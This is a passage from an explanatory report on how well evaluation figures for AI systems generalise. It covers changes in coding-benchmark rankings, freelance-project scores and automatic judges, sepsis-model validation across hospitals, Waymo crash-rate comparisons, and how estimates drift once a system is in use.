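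Cognition, the company that runs the benchmark, later made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 2 → 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 3 → 6 |
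| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 5 → 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 6 → 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 7 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 8 → 7 |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 24 kept the same order, though SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Scores fell by 9 to 27 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 11 points to 28. A company could use either version to shortlist models, but would have to review patches to its own code to learn how many it could merge.

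### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The score is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

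When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports more recent scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by only one of the 240 projects. Fable's score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so its lead is far larger than chance would explain.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety, which created the benchmark with Scale AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and two other models up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. It limited spending to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

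Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI agent. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until it accepted about as much work by four older models as people had. They then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
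| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the newer models' success rates by a factor of two to three. One reason is that checking a project can require the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D model in design software to notice.

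Even the human judges' scores don't measure what share of all freelance work an AI could do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole job. A client also can't judge from a project's length whether an AI is likely to succeed. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken professionals longer.

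### Patients at a new hospital

In external validation, medical researchers test a model at a hospital that wasn't involved in developing it. They usually report the AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a patient who falls ill received a higher risk score than one who doesn't.

The model may rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. If its estimates are twice the true risk for everyone, the ranking and the AUC are the same as if the estimates were correct. To find out whether it is better than another model, a hospital has to test both on the same patients, because neither a good AUC nor correct probabilities for one model can show this.

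The best-known example is a model sold by the medical-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 validation at the University of Michigan's hospital measured an AUC of 0.63 and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external validations.

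Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Most of its alerts were still false alarms, and its performance varied considerably between institutions.

A high AUC is compatible with many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose a model detects 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 15% of other patients. If its risk scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, its AUC is about 0.91. For 10,000 patients:

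| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 3% | 240 | 1,455 | 14% |
| 6% | 480 | 1,410 | 25% |

The AUC is the same in all three rows, but doctors in the first hospital would answer about 19 false alarms for every real case, and those in the last about three. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends also reporting the share of cases detected and the share of alerts that are correct, at the threshold the hospital will use.

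Recent reviews find that a model's AUC often falls at new hospitals. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviews 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery. Only 15 tested their main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent investigators. One model's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.60, another's from 0.892 to 0.782, and a third's only from 0.738 to 0.730. These figures can't be used to rank the three models, because they come from different patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that the AUC of models that predict kidney injury in intensive care often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data.

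Researchers check a model's predicted probabilities less often than its ranking of patients. Only nine of the 45 studies in *Before Sepsis Strikes* analysed calibration explicitly. *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy* found that most models still ranked patients adequately in new data, but in the few cases where researchers checked calibration, the models were no longer well calibrated.

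*Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* developed a model on 366 patients at one hospital and tested it on 127 at another. The AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65, though with so few patients the second figure has a margin of error of about 0.12. The study also compared predicted with actual risk on the log-odds scale and reported a slope of 0.81 and an intercept of −0.53. If both numbers describe the same line, a predicted risk of 50% at the second hospital corresponded to an actual risk of about 37%.

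*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes such changes to differences in how common a disease is, which patients doctors refer, how doctors treat them, and which scanners and laboratory tests they use. It describes the resulting decline in performance as an expected consequence of shifting data, not an exceptional failure.

### Crashes per mile

The absolute performance of driverless taxis can be measured directly, because their operator knows how far they have driven and has to report their crashes. Waymo's published figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is about 180 crashes, so the margin of error on the rate is roughly 0.1 either way.

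The comparison with human drivers is less certain than Waymo's own rate, because nobody records every human crash or mile the same way. Waymo estimates a human rate of 3.77 for the same areas, which makes its own rate 82% lower.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
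| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate is lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but its advantage over human drivers is larger in San Francisco, where the estimated human crash rate is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate depends on several choices. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Finally, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total miles people drive would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

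The estimate compares Waymo with all drivers in current traffic, including drunk and distracted ones. It doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Before releasing new software, Waymo decides separately whether its cars are safe enough.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than human drivers had overall, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures for Austin cover a later period and count only injury crashes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

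Even 271 million miles provide little evidence about the rarest events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but its own rate is based on only about three such crashes. An average can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involves an unusual hazard, such as a freeway closed for construction, and the cars crash 100 times as often there. That would raise the overall crash rate by only 0.1%. In 271 million miles, the cars would drive about 2,700 miles in those conditions, most likely without an injury crash. Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate excludes freeways, and its cities have no appreciable snow, so the comparison doesn't measure how its cars would do on freeways or in snow.

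### Why a valid estimate expires

The mix of cases can change after a system goes into use, partly because people respond to the system. Waymo's cars go where customers want to travel, so their mix of roads changes with demand. In the earlier document example, tool A was right on 90% of typed pages and 66% of phone photographs, or 78% of an equal mix. If customers learn that the office accepts photographs and start sending 70% of their documents that way, accuracy falls to

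$$0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 66\% = 73.2\%$$

The tool hasn't changed, and the original estimate was right for the documents that the office received then.

A system can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it. In the earlier hospital example, 3% of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model correctly flags 240 of the 300. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 90 of those 240 cases, the records will show 210 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 150. Its detection rate will appear to have fallen from 80% to 71%, and the share of correct alerts from 14% to 9%, because doctors used its alerts to prevent illness.

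METR notes that maintainers' standards may also change as AI agents write and review more code. They might later accept a patch they would reject today, or the reverse.

Williams and colleagues found that, for the median chatbot fault, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions while they were in service, so changes in users' requests may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations might improve forecasts.

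An operator can detect such changes by regularly checking a random sample of recent cases. Complaints are not a substitute, because users may not notice or report a mistake. The sample also has to be large enough to reveal the change. If the office checks 400 documents before the change and 400 after it, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the office could easily miss the five-point fall. With 1,000 documents each time, the margin is just under four points.

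The operator has to keep the checking procedure the same, or a stricter reviewer could make the model look worse. Williams and colleagues use identical automatic checks before and after release, and also search real conversations for kinds of fault not on their list. In the sepsis example, besides repeating the original calculation, the hospital would have to record which patients doctors treated because of an alert and estimate what would have happened to them without the alert.
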